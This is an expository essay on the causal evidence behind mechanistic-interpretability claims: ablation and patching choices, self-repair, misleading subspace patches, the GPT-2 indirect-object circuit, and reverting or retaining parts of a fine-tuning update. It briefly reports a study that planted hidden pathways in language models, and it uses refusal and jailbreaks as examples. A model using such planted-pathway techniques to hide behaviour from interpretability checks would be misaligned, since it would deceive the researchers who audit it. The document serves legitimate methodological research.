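# Evidence Standards for Causal Mechanism Claims About Neural Network Weights

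## What it means to say that weights cause a behaviour

A causal mechanism claim about a neural network is a statement that some part of the network produces some part of its behaviour. Researchers make such claims about single attention heads, whole layers and the changes that further training makes to a model's weights. Most of these claims come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what networks do by examining their internal computations. Researchers in this field usually alter something inside the network and observe the output, but they often word their claims more broadly than the alteration they tested.

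### Parameters, activations and updates

A network's parameters, most of which are weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same for every input. Activations are the values that the network computes from its parameters and a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of activations for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the stream h into h″ in two moves:

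h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention block, the sum of several attention heads. Each head computes how strongly one position should draw on the others and moves information between them accordingly. Its parameters are the query, key, value and output matrices. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple non-linear function. Because both blocks add to the stream, its final state equals the input vectors plus everything the components added, so it is natural to speak of one component's contribution. Each contribution still depends on what earlier components added.

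Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task or set of preferences. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the base model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, the update is the difference between them:

θ₁ = θ₀ + Δθ

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses this additive form, layer by layer, to carry an update from one model checkpoint to another with the same architecture. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of about 16.8 million. With either method, a researcher can add, remove or split the update.

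### Causes as things one could change

On the interventionist account of cause, X causes Y if an intervention on X, in specified circumstances, would change Y. *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses this account and the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings on a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but pushing the needle down would not cause one.

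An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Woodward lists four conditions. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y in any other way, as it does when patients in a drug trial recover because of a placebo effect. It must not depend on something else that influences Y, and it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalizes the idea with structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation that determines it from its direct causes. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes the resulting distribution of Y as P(Y | do(x)). This generally differs from P(Y | x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, but forcing the reading down does not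 change the chance of a storm.

Neural networks fit this scheme unusually well. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) explains that in simple feed-forward networks, the activations are the variables and the weights determine the equations that link them. Changing an activation therefore replaces one value in one run, while changing a weight alters an equation for every input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network, to arbitrary precision, and repeat the experiment exactly. Woodward's conditions, which take so much effort to meet in a medical trial, then hold almost by construction. When a researcher overwrites a weight matrix, nothing else determines its new value, the edit has no placebo effect, and the other matrices don't change. Confounding, the problem in the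 barometer example, is still possible when researchers observe without intervening, or when they compare two models that differ in their training data and in much else.

It is harder to choose the intervention and to interpret its result. "Remove this head" does not yet describe an experiment, because the head's output must take some value: zero, an average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines a causal effect as the difference between two settings of X against a background B:

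Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

In a non-linear system this difference depends on B. Suppose that two heads each write the right answer into the stream with a signal of 1, and the output equals the larger signal, max(1, 1) = 1. Setting either head to zero leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that the usual interventions systematically miss such causes. Dependence also need not pass along a chain, since one component can make a difference to a second, and the second to a third, without the first making any difference to the third.

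An intervention can also push a network into a state that it never enters by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods do this, sometimes harmlessly. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied the harmful kind by planting hidden pathways in four language models and running 1.4 million interventions. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. One of the methods, distributed alignment search, trains its intervention to be as effective as possible. When it was trained on a gender task with the more detectable kind of pathway present, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes ran mainly through the planted pathways, so the expected answer came from a route that the model does not use on ordinary text. Because Liu planted the pathways, the figure does not estimate how often this happens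 in ordinary models, but it does show that an optimised intervention will tend to use such a route where one exists.

Barez and colleagues caution that causally validating a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for the one a researcher changes.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from a lower level cannot settle a question at a higher one. What a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom is a question about association. Whether an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about intervention. Whether the aspirin stopped yesterday's headache is a counterfactual question, because it concerns what would have happened to that headache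 without the aspirin.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the three rungs to refusal, the tendency of a chat model to decline harmful requests. For association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict the label y, i.e. p(y | h) ≠ p(y). The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can conclude that a classifier can decode refusal from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a sufficiently good instrument could recover the word from the ripples even though nothing in the pond uses that information.

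In an intervention, the researcher replaces h with a fixed value h̃, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference justifies the claim that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold against new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal).

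The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. An answer holds for that one run of the network, and extending it to other prompts also requires an account of how the network works.

Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of his causal hierarchy because researchers can use a model that is detailed enough for counterfactual questions to answer questions about interventions and associations too. Controlled experiments alone are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, since nobody can take patients who have had a drug and run them again without it. But a researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with one vector changed, after fixing the random choice of words and stating what else stays constant. Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims about language models as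 largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as the variable. Overwriting a particular vector has a definite result on a particular prompt, but whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful has no definite answer until someone has shown which activations amount to recognising harm.

Many of these confusions shrink once a study names its estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. An estimate is the number that a researcher gets for it from finite data. For a component inside a network a common estimand is the indirect effect, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write as

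m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is the behaviour score, x the prompt, z the output of the component, z₁ its natural value and z₂ the replacement. Researchers usually average over a set of prompts. Changing the score, the set of prompts or the replacement changes the estimand, so two studies can report conflicting effects for the same head without either having made a mistake.

Interpretability papers are often imprecise about causal claims. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of 186 claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. They judged strength partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use out of habit, so the count measures possible overstatement. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, searched ten papers for a section stating the assumptions under which the causal conclusion follows. They found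 none, though six papers discussed some assumptions in passing. A larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders used only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section was unlikely to appear. The smaller audit is better evidence, even though one person did the coding and Lin and Liu hand-picked the papers.

### Five claims about one fine-tuned model

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, begin from an everyday case. The cardinals elect a new pope, and someone fine-tunes a language model on the news so that it answers "Who's the pope?" correctly. Suppose that the base model answers Francis, the fine-tuned model answers Leo, and the behaviour score is the margin of "Leo" over "Francis". People might then make any of these claims:

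- On this question, the activation at the last token in layer 17 carries the answer.
- The model needs the weights of the MLP block in layer 17 to give the answer.
- The layer-17 part of the update changed the answer from Francis to Leo.
- The model answers Leo because its training texts included reports of the election.
- The model identifies the office, looks up the latest holder and gives that name, whichever weights do the work.

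None of them follows from another. To test the activation, a researcher can run the model on a different question, such as who the president of France is, insert the layer-17 activation from the pope question, and see whether the answer changes to Leo. If it does, the activation is enough to produce the answer on these prompts, but layer 17 may not have put the name there. Nief and colleagues stress that replacing an activation also overwrites everything that had flowed into it from earlier layers, so the experiment cannot distinguish a component that extracts the fact from one that passes it on.

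To test whether the model depends on the block's weights, the researcher replaces them with zeros or other uninformative values and checks whether the margin for Leo collapses. This removes whatever the weights do on every input. If the margin collapses, the block may be doing something that every answer containing a person's name depends on, and the base model may have depended on it just as much to say "Francis". The finished model's dependence on the block is therefore no reason to attribute the answer "Leo" to the fine-tuning.

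The right comparison for the update is with the base weights. Nief and colleagues write a partly updated model as θ₀ + γ ∘ Δθ, where γ is a mask of zeros and ones and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Keeping only the layer-17 part of the update tests whether that part is enough to produce the new answer, and keeping everything else tests whether it is necessary. The two results can look contradictory if "Leo" appears only when the changes to layers 17 and 20 are both in place. Either change alone then recovers none of the gain, but removing either one loses all of it, so adding the two losses would attribute 200 per cent of the effect to the layers.

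To test a claim about training data, a researcher would retrain the base model under the same settings, with the reports of the election replaced by texts of the same form about something else. Deleting the reports would also change the amount and style of the training text. Nief and colleagues built a comparable pair of models for facts about actors and films. Both were trained on sentences of the same form, but only one model's data paired the actors in the order that the test used, so familiarity with the format could not explain the difference. Evidence about data does not locate anything in the weights, because a quiz sheet about popes might have produced much the same change in layer 17, and the same news reports in another order might have produced it somewhere else.

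The claim about looking up the latest holder concerns an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a computation's implementation, here the matrix multiplications, and its algorithm, meaning the representations and steps. Researchers know a network's implementation almost completely but often know very little about its algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an algorithm as one of several causal models that could solve the same task, with intermediate values that a researcher can set.

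In the pope case, one candidate algorithm uses a stored link from the word "pope" to the name "Leo", and another looks up an office and takes its latest holder. Both give the right answer, but an intervention can distinguish them. If the model uses the second, replacing its internal value for the office with that of the French presidency should make it name the president of France, whereas the first has no such value to replace. Mueller and colleagues require more, and treat an algorithm as essentially a complete causal graph of how the model will generalise. A claim that a model uses a particular algorithm does not refer to any weight matrix, so it should stay true when someone rewrites the weights in an equivalent form. The evidence for it must also count against other algorithms that would pass the same interventions.

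## Ablating and patching activations inside one model

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the behaviour score, then runs the same prompt again, overwriting the component's output with a replacement value. The weights stay the same, but later layers compute from the altered residual stream. The change in the score, averaged over many prompts, is the component's effect under that replacement.

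Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The common alternatives ask different questions:

| Replacement | What the later layers receive | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the component | What happens if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | Its average output over a reference set of prompts | How much depends on what varies in its output across that set? |
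| Resampled value | Its output on a different prompt | What happens if the component responds to the wrong prompt? |
| Optimised constant | The fixed vector that gives the model the lowest loss | How much must the model lose if this component cannot respond to the prompt? |

Suppose a head adds 5 units to the residual stream on every prompt, plus 1 when the answer is "Mary" and minus 1 when it is "John". Later layers have adapted to the constant 5. Setting the head's output to zero removes the constant along with the signal, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to names. Setting it to its mean, 5, removes only the signal. Replacing it with the output from a random prompt gives 4 or 6, which signals the right name half the time and the wrong name the other half.

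Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy and suspected this kind of dependence on average values. They used mean ablation instead, which requires choosing prompts to average over. In their task, one of two people gives the other something, and the model has to name the recipient. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". One name occurs twice in all these sentences, so an average over them would preserve that information and help the model solve the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

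Mean ablation has critics too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists their objections: the average can be a state the model never enters, and replacing activations with it can change performance unpredictably and removes variation that the model may need for other purposes.

### Patching in two directions

In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from a contrasting prompt. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a course page on causal localisation, uses "The capital of France is" as the clean prompt and "The capital of Germany is" as the corrupted one. The researcher stores the activations from both runs, then copies one from one run into the other. The prompts should have the same length and structure so that the patch lands on the matching token.

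The patch can go either way. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring back "Paris" when everything else comes from the Germany prompt. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary when everything else is intact. Researchers usually put the result on a common scale. For a clean activation in a corrupted run, the normalised recovery is

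recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Let m be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin", where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability. Suppose m is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises m to 2, the recovery is 6/8, or 75 per cent. If copying the same head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers m only to 3, the loss is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. One would expect both results if several heads carry information about the country and any one of them is nearly enough. If the model needed two heads together, the recovery would be small and the loss large, as with the two layers in the pope example.

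Patching also tests only what differs between the prompts. Both of these prompts ask for a capital, so a component that represents that request has much the same output in both runs and will score close to zero, however much the answer depends on it.

Recovery does not measure a share of the behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for aligned prompts of equal length, patching every position of a layer always recovers exactly 100 per cent, because the rest of the network then computes from the other prompt's state alone. Patching only part of a layer can recover more than 100 per cent, because a run that mixes two prompts can produce a stronger answer than either prompt alone. In Pythia-410m, a small research model, copying the state at just the adjective and the verb of a film review recovered 121.7 per cent at one layer.

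Ordinary patching measures everything that follows from a change, by every route. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the route from a sender, such as one attention head, to a receiver, such as another head's query or the final residual stream:

1. Run the original prompt and the new prompt, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the new prompt. Hold every other attention head at its stored original output, but let the MLP blocks recompute.
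3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the score.

Because the other heads' outputs cannot change in step 2, the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLP blocks. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the output.

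### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the sentences about Mary and John. They scored the behaviour as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. The score averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

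Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found that only a few late heads had much effect. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer first, then head) sharply lowered the score. These heads attend mostly to the right name and copy it, so the researchers called them name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right answer less likely.

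The next round of patching targeted the name movers' queries, which determine where they attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through these queries. They are called S-inhibition heads because replacing their output made the name movers attend more to the repeated name, which is the subject (S) of the sentence. The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition.

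To find out what the S-inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from sentences that differed in one respect at a time. With the normal signals the score was 3.55. Reversing the information about which position held the repeated name brought it down to −0.99, and reversing the information about the name itself brought it to 1.77. With both reversed, the score was −3.16, almost the mirror image of normal performance. A simple sum approximates all six combinations they tried:

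score ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. The average prediction error was 7 per cent of the normal score. This is much stronger evidence than a list of important heads because it predicts how much the score changes and in which direction.

The finished circuit has 26 heads, and mean-ablating all other heads preserves 87 per cent of the original score. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John.

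Unexpectedly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5 per cent. Path patching in the damaged model revealed heads that had contributed little before and now wrote the right name into the output. The researchers classed eight of them as backup name movers. Four behaved much like the originals, while the others resembled them less closely, for example by copying both names equally. Head 10.7, which normally works against the right answer, slightly favoured it after the ablation.

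The circuit also failed its hardest test, so its good performance on its own did not show that it was complete. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two scores as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the original score.

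### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They asked the model to complete factual statements and ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Dropout may encourage such backups, but it can't be the whole explanation.

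McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's chosen answer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also disturbs later layers.

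Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this gap into a definition:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

DE is the direct effect of the ablated head. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablation removes that contribution, then ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary training text and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

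Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before a transformer produces its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with no components after it

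Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling raises the logit by 0.30 and removing the head lowers it by 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because a 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Zero ablation can distort the scale most. Zeroing the output of one head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting it.

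In another mechanism, a later component normally cancels part of an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later MLP block responds by removing 0.7x. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons often do much of this subtracting, and that the neurons differ between prompts.

A small drop after ablation is therefore compatible with an idle component, but also with a backup, a change of scale, or the end of a subtraction. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which studies further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, or edges, shows that ablating edges one at a time can miss their combined effect. On the indirect-object task, the median share of circuit edges that mattered individually was 0 per cent in models without that training and 15 per cent in models with it.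 Yet in the trained models, cutting all the circuit's edges together reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried that self-repair will hinder the search for circuits than that it will distort measurements of effect size. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so their effects can be noticed even when badly underestimated. That is reasonable for the strongest components, but self-repair can be complete on a narrow task, as it nearly was for the name movers. An experimenter who ablated only those three heads would have dismissed the most direct contributors to the answer. Ablating suspected substitutes together, measuring direct effects, or holding the normalisation fixed gives a fairer test.

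### How circuit scores change with the ablation method

To score a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation and a normalised measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the score of the intact model, m(C) the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) the score with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the rest kept, so its ideal value is 0. Both m(C) and m(∅) depend on the value that replaces the ablated activations, so changing that value can change the faithfulness or completeness of the same circuit.

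Sometimes the choice of ablation method changes the verdict on a circuit completely. *Circuit Condensation* evaluates its circuits by giving the excluded edges their values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation instead, the circuits for a code documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Sensitivity to the method seemed to grow with the number of ablated edges, which makes sense because testing a small circuit leaves almost the whole network in an artificial state.

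Resampling, which replaces activations outside the circuit with values from another prompt, tends to be a lenient test because those values are realistic and carry over whatever the two prompts have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore treats accuracy under resampling as an upper bound on what a circuit could do alone. It also reports the model's accuracy with only the circuit removed, which should be close to zero if the circuit is necessary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* similarly reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection, and mean ablation led to much more complete ones.

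Zero ablation can also mislead when it is applied to every head outside the set being tested. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle different languages, ran this test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One comparison set of heads got the highest scores on several languages, although removing those heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The high scores could reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that had been interfering with the task.

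The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum, so that 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating the heads the study had identified restored ordinary addition in 100 per cent of cases, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each example. However, the experiment ablated only a few heads, which is easier than ablating everything outside a small circuit.

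A better experimental design can matter more than the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the known backup heads in GPT-2 Small by ranking heads, and scored the rankings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. Ranking them by their effect when other heads were already ablated scored 0.941 to 0.974 across the four replacements tested. Even a result that holds for every replacement value doesn't show that a circuit is unique, since different circuits can pass the same test.

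### Dormant pathways

So far the patches have replaced a component's whole output. Researchers often want something finer, because a network may represent a feature such as "the repeated name comes first" as a direction that cuts across many neurons. They then patch only the part of the activation along that direction. If v is a vector of length 1, and a_A and a_B are the activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

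a_patched = a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. On input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero on every input.

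Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should give this output, but the third unit still has the value 1. The patch uses variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They looked for the position signal between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, using distributed alignment search, the method from Liu's experiments that trains its own direction. Their measure was the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name, so values above 100 mean that the preference has reversed on average:

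| What they patched after or in layer 8 | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the single MLP direction had a large effect, while patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, and it closely resembled the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such an effect does not require the layer to have learned anything about names. This counts against the objection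 that the MLP really contains two position signals that normally cancel out.

The argument also applies to weight edits. ROME, a method for changing a learned fact, adds a rank-one matrix to the output weights of an MLP block. Other researchers had found that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a one-dimensional intervention on the activations can closely approximate a ROME edit, and that this intervention depends almost entirely on the disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

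Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these are ordinary facts about distributed representations, because the activations that inputs produce can have components in directions that the next layer ignores. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They calculate that removing the unit's disconnected part leaves the patch with only 20 per cent of its effect and an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer.

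This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the misleading direction also passes, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction in its hidden layer, and both vectors reduce to that direction. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot separate genuine from misleading directions in this example, though for a different reason than the one they give.

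They also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's actual answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this, and argue that a component which moves the preference by half is important when several components contribute to the behaviour. The criticism is stronger for factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may do nothing more general than produce that one answer. The indirect-object experiment doesn't have this flaw, since its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

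Both groups agree that the position signal is in the residual stream after layer 8 and barely present in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues establish that a successful patch along a trained direction does not show that the unpatched model uses that direction. Wu and colleagues establish that having a disconnected part is not enough reason to reject a direction, and that a direction needs to be tested on new examples.

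Tanyel and Ayvaz treat the dispute as a case of a more general result. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only when the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. For example, if the input changes the activation by (1, 0) and the output equals the second coordinate, patching the whole activation does nothing, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an effect of one half.

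A method that rewards larger effects will favour such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, distributed alignment search with its usual training objective found a direction in the final state that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole prompt. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt removed most of the excess across fourteen models. The effect of patching the whole activation at the same site is therefore a useful reference for any trained direction. The MLP direction fails this comparison badly, with an effect of 46.7 per cent against −8 per cent for the whole activation. The residual-stream direction does represent the signal, but it also overstates the effect, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent.

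### From a site to the weights

A patch that passes all these checks still cannot identify the weights that produced the information at the patched site because, as Nief and colleagues stress, it overwrites everything that flowed into that site. Patching a whole layer recovers 100 per cent at every layer, whichever layer did the decisive computation.

Comparing neighbouring sites helps locate where a signal is added. At the last token of the indirect-object sentences, Wu and colleagues could control the position signal in 11 per cent of cases at the input to layer 8, 48 per cent at the output of its attention block, and about 69 per cent at the end of the layer. Attention in layer 8 evidently adds much of the signal at that token. But an attention head combines information that earlier weights computed at other tokens, so its output can change because its own matrices differ or because its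 input does.

Settling this requires evidence about the matrices. Wang and colleagues gathered some for the name movers. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by the head's value and output matrices, then checked which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They did not complete similar checks on the heads that detect repetition, so the evidence for what those heads do comes mainly from attention patterns and patching.

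Activation patching can point to the wrong weights in a fine-tuned model. Suppose that fine-tuning changes only an MLP block in layer 5, which now writes a new name into the residual stream, and that a head in layer 9 copies this name to the output as it would any other. Patching the layer-9 head changes the answer, even though its weights are identical to those of the base model. Taking the replacement activation from the base model leaves the same ambiguity, because that activation also depends on all earlier layers. A researcher has to change the weights to find out that layer 5 is responsible.

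## Reverting and retaining parts of a fine-tuning update

In the last example, returning the layer-5 MLP block to its base weights makes the model lose the new name. Returning the layer-9 head to its base weights does nothing, because those weights never changed.

An edit of this kind is a reversion. It returns chosen parameters of the fine-tuned model to their base values and leaves the rest of the update in place. Retention is the opposite edit: it keeps the chosen part of the update and returns everything else to the base values. With γ again as the mask that selects the chosen parameters, the two edited models are

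reverted: θ₁ − γ ∘ Δθ

retained: θ₀ + γ ∘ Δθ

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, use the two edits together and turn each into a number. For a set of parameters C and a behaviour score m,

necessity cost(C) = m(θ₁) − m(C reverted)

recovery(C) = (m(C retained) − m(θ₀)) / (m(θ₁) − m(θ₀))

Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 40 to 90 per cent. If reverting C lowers accuracy to 85 per cent, the model loses 5 points, a tenth of the gain. If retaining C alone gives 70 per cent, it recovers 30 of the 50 points gained, or 60 per cent.

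Reverting C is the same edit as retaining everything except C. If this edit removes little of the update's effect, the rest of the update is nearly enough to produce that effect without C. The result doesn't show what C could do without the rest.

### Two parts with the same importance

The relation between the two numbers is easiest to see in an update with only two parts, A and B. Let y be the score, with y(0) = 0 for the base model and y(AB) = 1 for the full update. In the redundant case, either part alone raises the score to 1. In the joint case, neither part raises the score without the other. In the additive case, each part adds 0.5.

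| Case | y(A) and y(B) | Cost of reverting A | Recovery from A alone | Interaction | Average contribution of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Joint | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The interaction term measures how far the whole update departs from the sum of its parts:

interaction = y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(0)

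The last column averages what A adds when it comes first and what it adds when B is already there:

average = ½[y(A) − y(0)] + ½[y(AB) − y(B)]

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and it is a common way to give each part of a system a single importance number. Here it is 0.5 in every case. With the gain set to 1, the average is half the sum of cost and recovery, while the interaction is cost minus recovery. Reporting only the average therefore omits the interaction, which distinguishes the cases. This matters to someone who wants to remove the behaviour, because they can revert either part in the joint case but must revert both in the redundant one.

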